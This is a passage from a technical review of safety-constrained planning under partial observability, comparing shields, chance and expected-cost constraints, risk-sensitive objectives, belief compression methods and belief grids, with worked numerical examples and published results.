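| Maze of traps, 16 × 16 | 257 | 6,314 s | 1,504 s |
| Maze of traps, 20 × 20 | 401 | Timed out | 1,605 s |
| Escape, 8 × 8 | 10,368 | 1,510 s | 213 s |
| Escape, 10 × 10 | 16,391 | Timed out | 1,609 s |
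| Interception, 16 × 16 | 49,235 | Timed out | 4,601 s |

Carr and colleagues claim that a shield can now cover worlds two orders of magnitude larger than before. Their state counts support a factor of about five, from 10,368 states to 49,235. They also succeeded in parts on a still larger escape task, but could not count the states of its full model.

The combined shields allowed no violations. With them, agents reached the goal in 75% of runs during learning, compared with 90% with a single shield and 25% with none. After learning, agents with either kind of shield reached it in 95% of runs, and unshielded agents in 40%. The paper's violation counts for unshielded agents are identical to those from 2022, even though the earlier averages covered six tasks and this study used four, so the counts are best not treated as a second measurement.

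### Keeping the probability of harm below a limit

A designer who cannot rule harm out can limit its probability instead. In a chance-constrained POMDP, the agent maximises reward while keeping the probability of ever reaching a harmful state below a limit $\Delta$. The support is no longer enough, because it records only which states are possible, and a state with probability 0.001 can call for a different action than one with probability 0.3. Even the ordinary belief, which includes these probabilities, may not be enough.

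Suppose a drone must not fly over a crowd and cannot tell whether it has. It is off course with probability 0.1 and, if so, spends both of the next two minutes over the crowd. The probability of being over the crowd is 0.1 in each minute, and the probability of being over it at least once is also 0.1. If instead gusts carry the drone over the crowd with probability 0.1 in each minute independently, the probability for each minute is the same, but the probability of being over the crowd at least once rises to 0.19.

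To tell these cases apart, the planner has to ask how likely harm is in the second minute given that the first was safe. The answer is 0 for the drone that may be off course and 0.1 for the one in gusts. In general, let $r(b)$ be the probability that the present state is harmful. Let $b^{\text{safe}}$ be the belief with the harmful states removed and the rest rescaled to add up to 1. The probability of harm from now on is then

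$$\mathrm{er}(b)=r(b)+\big(1-r(b)\big)\sum_o \Pr(o\mid b^{\text{safe}},a)\,\mathrm{er}(\bar b^{a,o}),$$

where $\bar b^{a,o}$ is the result of updating $b^{\text{safe}}$ instead of $b$. Runs that have already gone wrong leave the calculation, so that it counts each of them once. Rodrigues Quemel e Assis Santana, Thiébaux and Williams (2016), in *RAO*, use this quantity, the execution risk, in a search algorithm that finds optimal deterministic policies over a finite horizon.

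The safety calculation conditions on the run being "safe so far", whether or not the agent has observed this. If the drone drifts over the crowd without noticing, it continues its mission and keeps collecting rewards. Expected reward therefore still depends on the ordinary belief, which includes the runs that have gone wrong. *Risk Aware Adaptive Belief-dependent Probabilistically Constrained Continuous POMDP Planning* (Zhitnikov and Indelman, 2022) shows that the safety and reward calculations also use different probabilities for future observations. One way to keep the information for both in a single summary is to add a flag to the hidden state that records whether harm has happened, and keep a belief over the state and flag together. If harm always ends the run, or the agent always notices it, the ordinary belief already contains this information.

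The agent must also know how much of its risk allowance is left. When the present risk is $r$, the average risk over the next observations may be at most $(\Delta-r)/(1-r)$, but the agent can take more risk after some observations than others. With a limit of 0.01, the delivery robot uses only 0.0009 by entering at $q=0.001$. It can use the remaining 0.0091 by also entering on 30% of the trips where $q=0.3$, which raises its average reward from 9.8 to 9.86. Whether it may enter at $q=0.3$ therefore depends on what it would have done on the other trips.

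This dependence makes planning hard even when the state is visible. *Vulcan* (Ayton and Williams, 2018) gives it as the reason earlier algorithms needed strong heuristics or could handle only relatively small problems. The dependence also makes unfinished searches unreliable. *RAO\** estimates risk from the part of the plan it has explored. In an example from *Expectation Optimization with Probabilistic Guarantees in POMDPs with Discounted-sum Objectives* (2018), the risk limit is 2/3, and *RAO\** stops early with a plan whose estimated risk is 1/4 but whose actual risk is 3/4.

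### Keeping expected safety cost within a budget

A constrained POMDP limits the expected total safety cost. The belief is enough to predict that cost for the same reason it is enough to predict reward. A smaller summary is also enough if it meets the extra condition from the room example.

The agent then maximises expected reward minus $\lambda$ times safety cost, and the designer adjusts the weight $\lambda$ until the expected cost fits the budget. For the delivery robot, the right weight is $2/0.3\approx 6.67$. Entering is then clearly worthwhile at $q=0.001$, while at $q=0.3$ the penalty exactly equals the extra reward of 2. The robot can therefore enter at random on 30% of the trips where $q=0.3$, which is the same solution as under the chance constraint. The two constraints coincide here because harm can happen only once per trip. If harm can recur, an expected-cost constraint counts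 every instance, while a chance constraint depends only on whether any harm occurred.

A constraint on average cost can be met even when a few runs have a high cost. An average budget of 0.05 per run allows a cost of 0.05 in every run, or a cost of 5 in one run out of a hundred and none in the rest. *Optimizing Expectation with Guarantees in POMDPs* contrasts such constraints with hard ones, which must hold in every run.

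Zhitnikov and Indelman (2024), in *Anytime Probabilistically Constrained Provably Convergent Online Belief Space Planning*, describe further problems with planners that enforce an expected-cost limit while the robot is running. Several of these planners satisfy the limit only once their search has converged, which the robot may not have time for. They also apply the limit only from the current belief. The robot will apply the limit again at its next decision, so its plan assumes future actions that it may later rule out.

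### Limiting the tail of the cost distribution

Two common objectives put extra weight on bad outcomes. Conditional value at risk, or CVaR, is the average cost in the worst fraction of cases. If a policy costs 100 in 5% of runs and nothing otherwise, the mean is 5, the CVaR of the worst 10% is 50 and the CVaR of the worst 5% is 100. Exponential utility minimises

$$\frac{1}{\eta}\ln E\big[e^{\eta C}\big],$$

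where $C$ is the total cost and a larger positive $\eta$ means more aversion to risk. For small $\eta$ this is close to the mean plus $\eta/2$ times the variance.

Most objectives of this kind require an agent to know the cost it has already incurred. Suppose a robot's electronics fail above a total radiation dose of 10. One route gives a dose of 2. Another gives nothing with probability 0.9 and 10 with probability 0.1, so its average is 1. A robot with no dose so far can take the second route without exceeding the limit. A robot that has already absorbed 5 should take the first, although both robots have the same belief about the routes.

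Without a dosimeter, the robot must also infer its past dose. Bäuerle and Rieder (2015), in *Partially Observable Risk-Sensitive Markov Decision Processes*, proved that an optimal policy can then rely only on the joint distribution of the hidden state and the cost so far, plus the time if the objective discounts later costs. Their result covers any continuous, strictly increasing penalty on total cost, under technical conditions that all problems with finitely many states and actions satisfy.

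Separate distributions for the dose already absorbed and the dose still to come are not enough, because they omit the correlation between the two. Suppose a radiation source is equally likely to be on or off. If it is on, the robot has already absorbed 8 and will absorb 4 more by staying. If it is off, both doses are zero. Staying takes the total above 10 with probability 0.5, but calculating from the separate distributions as if the doses were independent gives 0.25.

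CVaR needs the same joint distribution. To calculate it, one can choose a threshold $w$ and minimise

$$w+\frac{1}{\alpha}E\big[\max(C-w,0)\big]$$

over $w$, where $\alpha$ is the fraction of worst cases. How far the total will exceed $w$ depends on past and future cost together.

The joint distribution is much larger than the belief, but it simplifies in two cases that Bäuerle and Rieder work out. If the cost does not depend on the hidden state, the agent always knows what it has incurred and can keep the ordinary belief and a running total. With exponential utility, the agent can keep a single distribution over hidden states, in which each state's weight reflects the cost the agent would have incurred on the way there. Without discounting, and with $c(s,a)$ for the cost of action $a$ in state $s$, its update is

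$$\hat b'(s')\propto O(s',a,o)\sum_s T(s,a,s')\,e^{\eta c(s,a)}\,\hat b(s).$$

If two states are equally likely and the past cost would be 2 in one and 0 in the other, the higher-cost state gets a weight of 0.88 with $\eta=1$. When the cost does not depend on the hidden state, the extra factor cancels and the ordinary belief is enough.

The exponential case is older than the general theorem. In *Multivariate Utility Optimization*, Laschos, Seidel and Obermayer (2018) trace it to work from 1997 by Baras and James and by Fernandez-Gaucherand and Marcus, among others. They extend it to penalties that are sums of exponentials, for which the agent keeps one weighted distribution per term. With 100 hidden states and two terms, the agent stores about 200 numbers, while a joint distribution over the same states and 1,000 cost levels has 100,000. The method covers only finite problems, and its advantage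 shrinks as the number of terms grows.

### Planning online under probabilistic constraints

A chance constraint averages the probability of safety over what the agent might observe. Zhitnikov and Indelman give an example with three equally likely observations, after which the agent would be safe with probability 0.1, 1 and 1. The average is 0.7, so the action meets a safety requirement of 0.7 even though one of the three observations would leave the agent with a 0.9 probability of being unsafe.

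Their alternative sets a threshold for each belief:

$$\Pr\big(\text{every future belief gives safety a probability of at least } \delta\big)\ge 1-\varepsilon.$$

With $\delta=0.7$ and $\varepsilon=0$, the action in the example fails. The planner uses the ordinary belief for both reward and safety, so it does not need a second belief conditioned on having stayed safe. It can also accept or reject an action as soon as its sampled futures are enough to decide. *RAO\** discards some actions early as well, but those that remain may still break its constraint and need another check. In simulations of navigation and target tracking, the new planners were much faster than a chance-constrained baseline and avoided collisions equally well.

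Zhitnikov and Indelman also criticise chance constraints for becoming stricter as the horizon grows. But a limit on the risk of a whole mission should be harder to meet when the mission is longer. A robot that is safe with probability 0.999 at each of 100 steps has only a 90% chance of staying safe throughout, if the risks are independent. The threshold on each belief does not limit this total risk. With $\delta=0.99$ and independent risks, it allows a 63% chance of harm over 100 steps. A designer who wants to limit the risk of the whole mission would have to raise $\delta$ as the horizon grows.

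The 2024 planner by Zhitnikov and Indelman applies the same kind of constraint in Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of possible actions and observations by repeated simulation. When an action breaks the constraint, the planner removes it from the tree, along with its effect on the value estimates of earlier actions. Some online shields skip the second step, so forbidden actions still influence the choice among allowed ones. The planner also checks the belief after each action but before the next observation. If it has to stop early, the tree contains only actions that satisfy the constraint in the futures simulated so far. In simulations, its choices were much safer than the baseline's, even after very few searches, and earned more reward. But the planner represents each belief by a set of sampled states, so it treats a dangerous state missing from the sample as impossible.

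## Projecting beliefs onto a few numbers

The early methods for compressing beliefs replace a distribution over hundreds or thousands of states with a single state or a short list of numbers, and plan with that. They were designed to earn reward and did not treat harm separately.

### The most likely state, with and without entropy

The crudest summary is the most likely state, which the agent treats as the truth. Roy and colleagues tested this in a simulated maze of two circular corridors. The robot's ordinary readings show roughly how far along a corridor it is, but not which corridor it is in. A separate sensing action identifies the corridor with certainty. An agent that keeps only the most likely state discards its uncertainty about the corridor, so it never has a reason to use the sensor. It guessed the corridor and was right about half the time.

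In a second test, the robot started at one of two places in a long corridor and did not know which way it was facing. The reward was +1,000 for declaring the goal in the right place, −1,000 for declaring it in the wrong place and −1 for each move. The most-likely-state controller declared the goal in the wrong place about half the time, so the average reward from its declarations was about zero. Under a better policy, the robot drove past the goal to a laboratory door, worked out its orientation there and came back. With these rewards, even a detour of several hundred moves would have been worthwhile.

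An obvious repair is to add the belief's entropy,

$$H(b)=-\sum_s b(s)\ln b(s),$$

which measures how spread out the belief is. At the blind crossing this repair is perfect. With only two hidden states, the most likely state and the entropy together determine $p$ exactly.

With more states, very different beliefs can share both numbers. Suppose the robot in the maze knows its position along the corridor, and gives probability 0.51 to the upper corridor and 0.49 to the lower. Or suppose it knows it is in the upper corridor, and gives 0.51 to one position and 0.49 to another. Both beliefs can have the same most likely state, and both have an entropy of 0.69. But the corridor sensor is essential in the first case and useless in the second. Roy and colleagues found that a controller built on this summary did very poorly in the maze for this reason.

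### Value-directed compression

Poupart and Boutilier derived their summary from the reward. Write the belief as a row of $|S|$ numbers and the summary as $z=bF$, where the matrix $F$ has $|S|$ rows and only $k$ columns. Let $T^{a,o}$ be the matrix with entries $T(s,a,s')\,O(s',a,o)$, so that $bT^{a,o}$ is the updated belief before division by the probability of the observation. The compression is lossless if there are smaller matrices $\tilde R$ and $\tilde T^{a,o}$ such that

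$$R=F\tilde R \quad\text{and}\quad T^{a,o}F=F\tilde T^{a,o}\quad\text{for every } a \text{ and } o.$$

This is the linear form of the two earlier conditions: the summary must predict the reward and its own next value. In geometric terms, the columns of $F$ must span a subspace that contains the reward and is closed under the dynamics. Repeated multiplication builds the smallest subspace of this kind:

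1. Start with the reward vectors, one for each action, with an entry for every state.
2. Multiply each vector by every $T^{a,o}$.
3. Keep a product only if it is not a linear combination of the vectors already kept, and repeat until nothing new appears.

Each number in $z$ is then the expected reward of an action after a particular future sequence of actions and observations, weighted by the probability of those observations.

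If the advertising screen at the crossing has ten pictures, there are 20 states. The reward for driving is 10 in every "clear" state and −1000 in every "person" state, whatever the picture. Multiplying this reward vector by the matrix for waiting and reading "nothing" gives $0.95\times 10=9.5$ in the "clear" states and $0.3\times(-1000)=-300$ in the "person" states. Every further product also doesn't depend on the picture, so it is a combination of these two vectors. The 20 probabilities can therefore be replaced by two numbers, the value of driving at once, $10-1010p$, and the value of driving only after a "nothing" reading, $9.5-309.5p$, where $p$ is the total probability of the "person" states.

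This procedure found the seven-dimensional summary of the 32-state coffee problem. Poupart and Boutilier argue that such reductions almost always depend on structure in the problem. If the dynamics and rewards were random numbers, the smallest suitable subspace would almost certainly be the whole space.

When the lossless summary is still too large, the designer fixes $k$ and minimises a weighted sum of the largest errors in the two conditions. The unknown $F$ multiplies the unknown $\tilde R$ and $\tilde T^{a,o}$, so this is not a linear program. Fixing either $F$ or the other two makes it one, and Poupart and Boutilier therefore alternate between the two programs. The weighted error never rises, but the procedure may stop before reaching even a local optimum. Poupart and Boutilier recommend a much higher weight on the dynamics than on the reward, since prediction errors compound. On the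 coffee problem, going below seven dimensions reduced the return by a small percentage.

*VDCBPI* (Poupart and Boutilier, 2004) combined this compression with a method for improving small controllers and applied it to synthetic network-management problems with up to 33 million states. Other algorithms at the time could handle at most a few thousand.

A designer who measures harm separately from reward can include the safety-cost vectors alongside the reward vectors in step 1. The summary then also predicts expected safety cost, which is enough if the safety constraint is a limit on expected cost.

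### Exponential-family PCA

A lossless value-directed compression has to work for every belief, but Roy and colleagues started from the beliefs that a robot has in practice. They collected 500 beliefs while a simple hand-written controller drove the robot around, then looked for a way to reconstruct each belief from a few numbers.

The usual way to project beliefs onto a few numbers is principal component analysis (PCA), which represents each belief as a weighted sum of a few fixed vectors, called bases, chosen to minimise the squared error. In the two-corridor maze, beliefs vary in only three ways: the position of the peak, its width, and the probability of each corridor. But PCA needed 10 to 15 bases. With ten, its reconstructions had spurious ripples and some negative probabilities, and the worst errors were at unlikely states.

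Squared error weights an error in a large probability the same as an equal error in a small one. Changing 0.5 to 0.4936 adds as much squared error as changing 0.0064 to zero, but only the second change makes the vehicle rule out anyone being on the crossing.

Exponential-family PCA, or E-PCA, replaces the weighted sum with its exponential, $\hat b=e^{U\tilde b}$, where $U$ holds the bases and $\tilde b$ the few numbers that describe the belief. It minimises

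$$\sum_s\Big[b(s)\ln\frac{b(s)}{\hat b(s)}-b(s)+\hat b(s)\Big],$$

which equals $\mathrm{KL}(b\,\|\,\hat b)$ when the reconstruction $\hat b$ adds up to 1. The true belief comes first, so the loss would be infinite if $\hat b$ gave zero to a possible state. (The exponential is always positive, so this cannot happen.) A small error $\delta$ at a state with probability $b(s)$ costs about $\delta^2/2b(s)$, which is 50 times as much at 0.01 as at 0.5.

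The loss is milder in the opposite case, where the true probability is zero. The penalty there is just $\hat b(s)$, so the reconstruction can leave a little probability on states that the agent has ruled out. Its support therefore includes every state, and a shield that works from supports could not use it to rule any out. The reconstruction still approximates the probabilities far better than ordinary PCA does. In the maze, four bases brought the average divergence down to 0.018.

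Planning needs a new method, because the value function is no longer a set of straight lines once the exponential has bent the space. Roy and colleagues choose a finite set of points in the reduced space and build an ordinary, fully observable decision problem on them:

1. Reconstruct the full belief at each point and compute the expected reward of every action.
2. For each action and observation, update that belief with Bayes' rule.
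3. Compress the result and assign it to the nearest point, or share it among several.
4. Add the probability of the observation to the transition between the two points.

Solving the resulting problem took 50 to 100 milliseconds. Finding the bases took much longer.

### What five or six bases could do

In a simulated building of 47.7 by 17 metres, divided into 799 one-metre squares, E-PCA with five bases reduced the average divergence to about 0.02. Ordinary PCA was much worse even with nine. In the corridor test, where both methods used five bases, the PCA policy stopped making false declarations but could not detect when it had reached the goal. Only the E-PCA policy drove on to the laboratory door. On a small, 40-state version of the maze, ordinary PCA did at least as well as E-PCA, so E-PCA's advantage appears to depend on the problem.

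The hardest task was to find a person wandering through a building with 20,230 map squares. The robot could see at most three metres, and the person moved at random. The belief has an awkward shape because probability disappears wherever the robot looks and spreads back after it leaves. A controller that always drove to the person's most likely location could miss somebody who slipped into a corridor it had already searched. The E-PCA policy, which used six bases, went partway down the corridor and then turned back to check the room, which kept the remaining probability in one place.

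The best E-PCA policy was almost as fast as a controller that could see the person throughout. The PCA policy, with 40 bases, was about six times worse. That comparison also reflects a difference in planning effort. The researchers repeatedly refined the set of points used by the best E-PCA policy, but they gave PCA a fixed set of 500 because they judged its reconstructions too poor to be worth refining. E-PCA also did much worse with a fixed set of points than with the refined set.

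### Small compression errors and bad policies

Wang, Crook and colleagues (2015), in *On the Linear Belief Compression of POMDPs*, re-examined the linear methods and found that a small compression error did not guarantee a good policy. They define $A=FF^{\dagger}$, where $F^{\dagger}$ is a kind of inverse of $F$ used to build the compressed model. Planning with the compressed model gives the same values as planning with the full model while multiplying the belief by $A$ before every step.

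Value iteration, the standard planning procedure, normally converges because each step multiplies any error by at most the discount factor $\gamma$, which is below 1. With compression, this bound becomes $\gamma\|A\|$, where $\|A\|$ is the largest factor by which $A$ can increase the total weight of a belief. Value-directed compression does not constrain $\|A\|$ to be small. If $\gamma=0.95$ and $\|A\|=1.2$, the bound is 1.14, and an error that grew at this rate would be about 490,000 times larger after 100 steps.

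Negative entries in $F$ cause a separate fault. To save work, planners discard any plan whose value vector is nowhere higher than another's. This test is safe in the compressed space only if $F$ has no negative entries. At the crossing, the compressed vector for driving is $(1,0)$, since the value of driving is the first stored number, and the vector for waiting is $(0,0)$. Driving's vector is at least as high in both entries, so the planner would discard waiting. But the first stored number is −10.2 at $p=0.02$, so the vehicle should wait. Adding 1,000 to every reward would remove the negative entries from $F$ and prevent this mistake without changing the best policy.

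Wang and colleagues observed both faults when they ran value-directed compression on a hallway navigation problem and on a coffee problem larger than the 32-state one. The first two rows of the table show results from the supposedly lossless procedure, each with a different numerical test for whether a vector is new.

| Average reward | Coffee | Hallway |
|---|---|---|
| "Lossless", rank test | −5.52 | 0.01 |
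| "Lossless", error threshold | −14.36 | 0.23 |
| Lossy | 10.88 | 0.24 |
| No compression | 11.16 | 0.34 |

With the rank test, the values diverged on both problems, even though the compression error on the hallway problem was around $10^{-10}$. With the error threshold on the coffee problem, the predicted value settled at an unreasonably high level because the planner had discarded the wrong plans, and the resulting policy was the worst of all. A planner's own value estimate therefore does not reliably show whether a compressed plan is good. The lossy version did far better than either "lossless" one on the coffee problem, probably because it chooses its vectors more carefully and is less sensitive to rounding.

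### Non-negative factorisation and a fix

Non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) avoids negative entries by approximating a matrix $B$ of sampled beliefs as the product $F\tilde B$ of two non-negative matrices. In 2007, Li and colleagues introduced a version for POMDPs that also pushes $FF^{\top}$ towards the identity matrix, which helps control $\|A\|$. In 2010, Theocharous and Mahadevan added a term that keeps neighbouring beliefs close after compression.

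Wang and colleagues show that neither version links reconstruction error to lost value. Even if the method reconstructs the current belief perfectly, the compressed model evaluates the next one through $A$ and may distort it.

Their own method, projective NMF, chooses a non-negative $F$ to minimise

$$\tfrac12\|B-FF^{\top}B\|^2+\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\|FF^{\top}\|^2.$$

The first term penalizes any change that multiplying by $A=FF^{\top}$ makes to the sampled beliefs. If this multiplication left every belief the agent could reach unchanged, and the compressed model used the same $A$, every policy would keep its exact value. The second term limits the growth of errors, and the designer sets its weight $\lambda$ by trial.

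The comparison included SARSOP, an uncompressed solver that saves effort by planning only around beliefs that good policies are likely to reach.

| Average reward (number of states) | Projective NMF | Li's NMF | Neighbour-preserving NMF | SARSOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue (4,097) | 23.5 | 23.1 | 13.2 | 24.2 |
| Life survey (7,841) | 89.9 | 73.3 | about −8,100 | 105.7 |
| Underwater navigation (2,653) | 530 | 355 | 490 | 734 |
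| Rock sampling (12,545) | 13.2 | 7.4 | 7.4 | 20.9 |

The new method beat the older factorisations on all four problems, but SARSOP beat them all and was much faster overall. On rock sampling, SARSOP took 130 seconds, while projective NMF spent about 80 hours on compression alone. All three factorisations failed on two further problems. In one, a home-care task, a sample of reachable beliefs varied in about 2,000 significant directions, too many for any small linear summary.

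Compression did better in one case, a restaurant-search dialogue with 4,096 states, 64 actions and 807 observations. In the version where users could change what they were looking for, SARSOP needed more than 15 hours for each set-up iteration and did not finish in acceptable time. Projective NMF produced a policy that made about three correct decisions for every incorrect one. Wang and colleagues call this reasonable quality, which may be true for restaurant search.

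### Can an agent ignore unlikely beliefs?

Roy and colleagues write that a belief spread across the whole building is so unlikely that "we can afford to ignore it." Even if the robot picks the wrong action in that case, they write, "the quality of our controller will be unaffected."

This is a fair approximation for expected reward in their tasks. Suppose the robot reaches a certain belief in one run out of 10,000, and choosing the wrong action there reduces the reward by 1,000. The average loss is 0.1 per run, a tenth of the penalty for a single move.

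The same belief can determine whether a system is safe. If the wrong action injures somebody, a fleet that makes a million runs a year will injure about 100 people. If the permitted risk is one in 100,000 per run, the robot exceeds it tenfold. A sample of 500 beliefs from separate runs would also miss this belief 95% of the time, leaving the method with no example of the belief that matters most. A sample would need about 30,000 beliefs to have a 95% chance of including it.

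A dangerous state can also have a low probability within a belief that occurs often. Suppose the true $p$ at the crossing is 0.02 and the reconstructed value is 0.004. The KL divergence is 0.016, which is below the average of 0.02 that Roy and colleagues took as good reconstruction in the 799-state building. But the vehicle would drive when it should wait, at an expected cost of 10.2. E-PCA preserves small probabilities better than squared error does, but Poupart and Boutilier's objection to KL divergence still applies, because it doesn't take into account which of those probabilities belong to dangerous states.

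Value-directed compression is better suited to this problem, as long as the harm appears in the reward or in an added cost vector. Its conditions apply to every state, and the lossy version minimises the largest error over all states, however rarely the agent visits them. It still has its numerical faults, and Roy and colleagues doubt that linear summaries can be small enough for real robots, whose beliefs tend to lie near curved surfaces.

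Roy and colleagues suggest collecting new beliefs with the improved policy and checking how well the existing bases reconstruct them. A robot could run the same check while it works and switch to a cautious action when reconstruction is poor. This would detect the belief scattered over the whole building, but not the small error at the crossing. To detect that error, the designer would have to deliberately sample hazardous situations or judge the compression by the actions that follow from it.

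### What planners use in 2025 and 2026

These methods are now mainly the foundations of the subject. *REBA* (2026) lists PCA-based compression among the classical planners, alongside methods that plan at a finite set of representative beliefs. *CompressedBeliefMDPs.jl* (Bhamidipaty and Kochenderfer, 2025) calls belief compression "often overlooked" compared with those methods and with online planners, which search ahead from the current belief while the agent is running. Bhamidipaty and Kochenderfer knew of no earlier package for belief compression in Julia or Python, and released one that lets the user combine any sampler, compressor and planner. Its seven compressors include ordinary PCA and two kinds of neural network.

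When two sampled beliefs have the same summary, the package's planner reconstructs whichever was stored first, which matters for safety. For the delivery robot that keeps only its position, the first belief stored at the door would have an occupancy probability of 0.001 nine times out of ten, and the planner would then also use it in place of the belief with a probability of 0.3.

Sample-based planners are now common in online search. The one in *Scalable Rao-Blackwellized Online Planning for High-Dimensional POMDPs* calculates part of the belief exactly and samples the rest. In tests, the better belief gave only a marginal gain until the planner also used the exact part when looking ahead. *Deep Belief Markov Models for POMDP Inference* (2025) trains neural networks to infer the belief, and *Deploying Physically and Epistemically Compliant Agents* (2026) trains agents to satisfy constraints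 on beliefs by having them imitate a planner.

The idea of keeping only what the decision needs survives in a different form. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Action-Conditioned Risk Gating for Safety-Critical Control under Partial Observability*, do not maintain a belief at all. Their controller condenses recent observations and actions into a short record, from which it predicts, for each possible action $a$, the risk $\hat\rho(a)$ of a safety violation in the near future. It also has several learned estimates of the action's value. With $Q^+$ for the highest of these and $Q^-$ for the lowest, it scores the action as

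$$\big(1-\hat\rho(a)\big)Q^+(a)+\hat\rho(a)\,Q^-(a),$$

so a riskier action gets a more pessimistic score. The controller then chooses the best-scoring action whose predicted risk is below a fixed limit, or the least risky action if none qualifies.

Liu and colleagues tested this on simulated insulin dosing, where the controller cannot see meals and insulin acts with a delay. Over 14 days, adult patients spent 82.0% of the time in the target glucose range and adolescents 71.6%, improvements of 7.6% and 14.7% over a belief-space planner. Total computing time fell from about 1,350 seconds to about 140. But time in range does not separate low blood sugar from high, which are different dangers. The belief-space planner kept adolescents out of low blood sugar more effectively but left them with high blood sugar for much longer, and two other learned controllers did the same for adults. The risk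 predictor also learns from recorded violations, so it can miss a harm that is rare in its training data or that develops beyond its short horizon, much as a sample of 500 can miss a rare belief.

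## Grids, mixed resolutions and short memory windows

Roy and colleagues compressed beliefs to a few numbers but still had to pick a finite set of points in the reduced space before they could plan. A grid planner skips the compression and picks its points in the original belief space. It computes values only at those points and estimates the value of any other belief from the points around it. Designers also apply grids to maps, sensor readings and the agent's memory of the past, ignoring differences smaller than some cell size. How much harm this does depends on where the cells are coarse and whether the agent can still use the exact belief.

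### Fixed grids

A regular grid of resolution $M$ contains every belief whose probabilities are all multiples of $1/M$. With $|S|$ states it has

$$\frac{(M+|S|-1)!}{M!\,(|S|-1)!}$$

points. Hauskrecht gives the counts for 20 states as 20, 210, 1,540, 8,855 and 42,504 for $M=1$ to 5. The smallest of these grids holds only the beliefs that are certain of one state, and the largest still moves probability in steps of 0.2. Steps of 0.05 would take about 69 billion points.

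The planner also needs a rule for valuing beliefs that fall between grid points. Nearest neighbour copies the value of the closest point. Linear interpolation writes the belief as a weighted average of grid points and averages their values with the same weights. If the weights are fixed in advance, either rule produces a fully observable problem with one state per grid point, which a planner can solve in polynomial time.

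Interpolation never underestimates the optimal value, whereas nearest neighbour can err in either direction. The optimal value function bends upwards, so a straight line between two of its points lies on or above it. At the blind crossing, a vehicle that must decide at once has a value of 10 at $p=0$ and 0 at $p=0.05$. Interpolating between them gives 6 at $p=0.02$, where the true value is 0 because the vehicle should wait. This upper bound is useful for judging how much a policy could improve, but an agent that plans with it is too optimistic about uncertain situations.

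### How fine a grid has to be

Even-Dar, Kakade and Mansour (2012), in *Planning in POMDPs Using Multiplicity Automata*, give a simple guarantee for grids. Let rewards lie between 0 and 1, and let any two beliefs in the same cell differ by at most $\delta$ in total absolute probability. The best policy for the grid then earns at most

$$\frac{2\delta}{(1-\gamma)^3}$$

less than the best policy for the original problem. The proof has three steps, and each contributes one factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$.

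1. The value of a fixed plan is a weighted average of its values in the individual states. Shifting the weights by $\delta$ therefore changes the value by at most $\delta/(1-\gamma)$.
2. The grid planner replaces the belief with the cell's representative at every step. The resulting errors add up over the discounted future to at most $\delta/(1-\gamma)^2$.
3. An agent that picks the best-looking action from values with an error of $\varepsilon$ can lose up to $2\varepsilon$ at each step, or $2\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$ in total.

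In the published version of the first step, two beliefs that start within $\delta$ of each other stay within $\delta$ as the plan runs. This holds on average over observations, but a single unlikely observation can drive the beliefs further apart. The bound still holds because values are also averages over observations.

At a discount factor of 0.95, the bound is $16{,}000\,\delta$. For $\delta=0.01$ the bound is 160, although the largest possible loss is 20. The formula of Subramanian and colleagues gave 23.2 for a belief error of the same size. Guaranteeing a loss below 0.2 would require $\delta=0.0000125$. A problem with two states would then need 160,000 cells. With 20 states, the paper's count of $(1/\delta)^{|S|}$ cells is about $10^{98}$.

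Even-Dar and colleagues give the bound as background for a method that avoids the exponent $|S|$. They describe a belief by the probabilities it assigns to a set of tests, which are sequences of future actions and observations. If $r$ tests determine the probabilities of all the others, the planner can use a grid over $r$ dimensions. These coordinates are no longer probabilities, and a badly chosen basis can require enormous weights to express a belief, which would magnify every rounding error. Much of the paper is therefore about finding a basis with small weights. The method helps most when $r is far below the number of states. But the tests cover everything the agent might observe, whether or not it affects reward, so the crossing with the ten-picture advertising screen would still need 20 dimensions, while value-directed compression needed two.

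### Rounding the belief at the crossing

An agent can use a grid only to look up future values while still updating its exact belief. At $p=0.02$, it would use that belief to calculate an immediate reward of −10.2 for driving, and it would wait. The danger is greater when the agent also replaces its belief with the nearest grid point.

Suppose the vehicle rounds $p$ to steps of 0.05. It then stores 0.02 as 0, calculates an expected reward of 10 for driving, and drives, although the true expected reward is −10.2. If it is still waiting when the detector reports a person, its stored probability stays at zero, as it did when the summary kept only the most likely state. The true probability rises to 0.22, and to 0.8 after a second "person" report.

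Rounding can also hide a risk that builds up slowly. In the version of the crossing where people come and go, one step turns $p$ into $0.01+0.8p$. Without readings, a vehicle that has just seen an empty crossing should let $p$ rise through 0.01 and 0.018 towards 0.05, where driving has an expected reward of −40.5. A vehicle that rounds after each step gets 0.01, stores 0, and repeats this for ever. A "person" report would still raise $p$, because the dynamics lift it above zero before the reading arrives, but without a report the vehicle would drive.

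The simplest repair is a floor, a smallest probability that the agent may store. If the vehicle stores 0.005 instead of 0, a "person" report raises $p$ to about 0.07 and the vehicle waits. This floor doesn't fix the first decision, because 0.005 is below the threshold of 0.0099 and the vehicle still drives when the true value is 0.02. A floor of 0.01 would fix that decision but would prevent the vehicle from ever driving, however many "nothing" readings it received. Floors also have to be smaller in larger worlds, because the floors for all the states must add up to less than 1. The 20 spots around a junction have about a million joint states, so each floor would have to be below one in a million.

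The vehicle could instead always round towards the hazard. It then stores 0.05 instead of 0.02 and correctly waits. But each "nothing" reading lowers 0.05 to 0.016, which the vehicle rounds back up to 0.05, so it waits for ever. The shield that could never rule out "occupied" had a similar problem. With more than two states, the direction of the hazard may also depend on the action. A person ahead makes driving dangerous, while a lorry close behind makes braking dangerous, and raising the probability of one state lowers the probability of the others.

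A better fix is to make the cells smaller where small differences matter. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds, $p/(1-p)$, by 14 after a "person" report and by 0.316 after a "nothing" reading. If each cell covers a factor of two in the odds, 14 cells reach from $p=0.0001$ to even odds. Covering the same range with equal cells of width 0.0001 would take 5,000. The vehicle would store 0.02 as about 0.015 and wait, which is correct. It would also choose correctly after the next reading, storing 0.004 and driving after "nothing", or storing 0.2 and waiting after "person".

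Even this grid fails over longer sequences, because the same rounding error recurs. A "nothing" reading should divide the odds by about 3.2, but on this grid it always divides them by 4. After two "person" readings and five "nothing" readings, the vehicle stores a probability of 0.004 and drives. The true probability is 0.0124, so it should have waited for a sixth "nothing" reading.

### Grids that grow where the planner needs them

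A designer can put small cells around a threshold only if its position is known, and that position depends on the solution of the planning problem. At the crossing, adding one free reading before the decision replaced the threshold of 0.0099 with two, at about 0.0007 and 0.031. Adaptive grids therefore alternate between planning and adding points.

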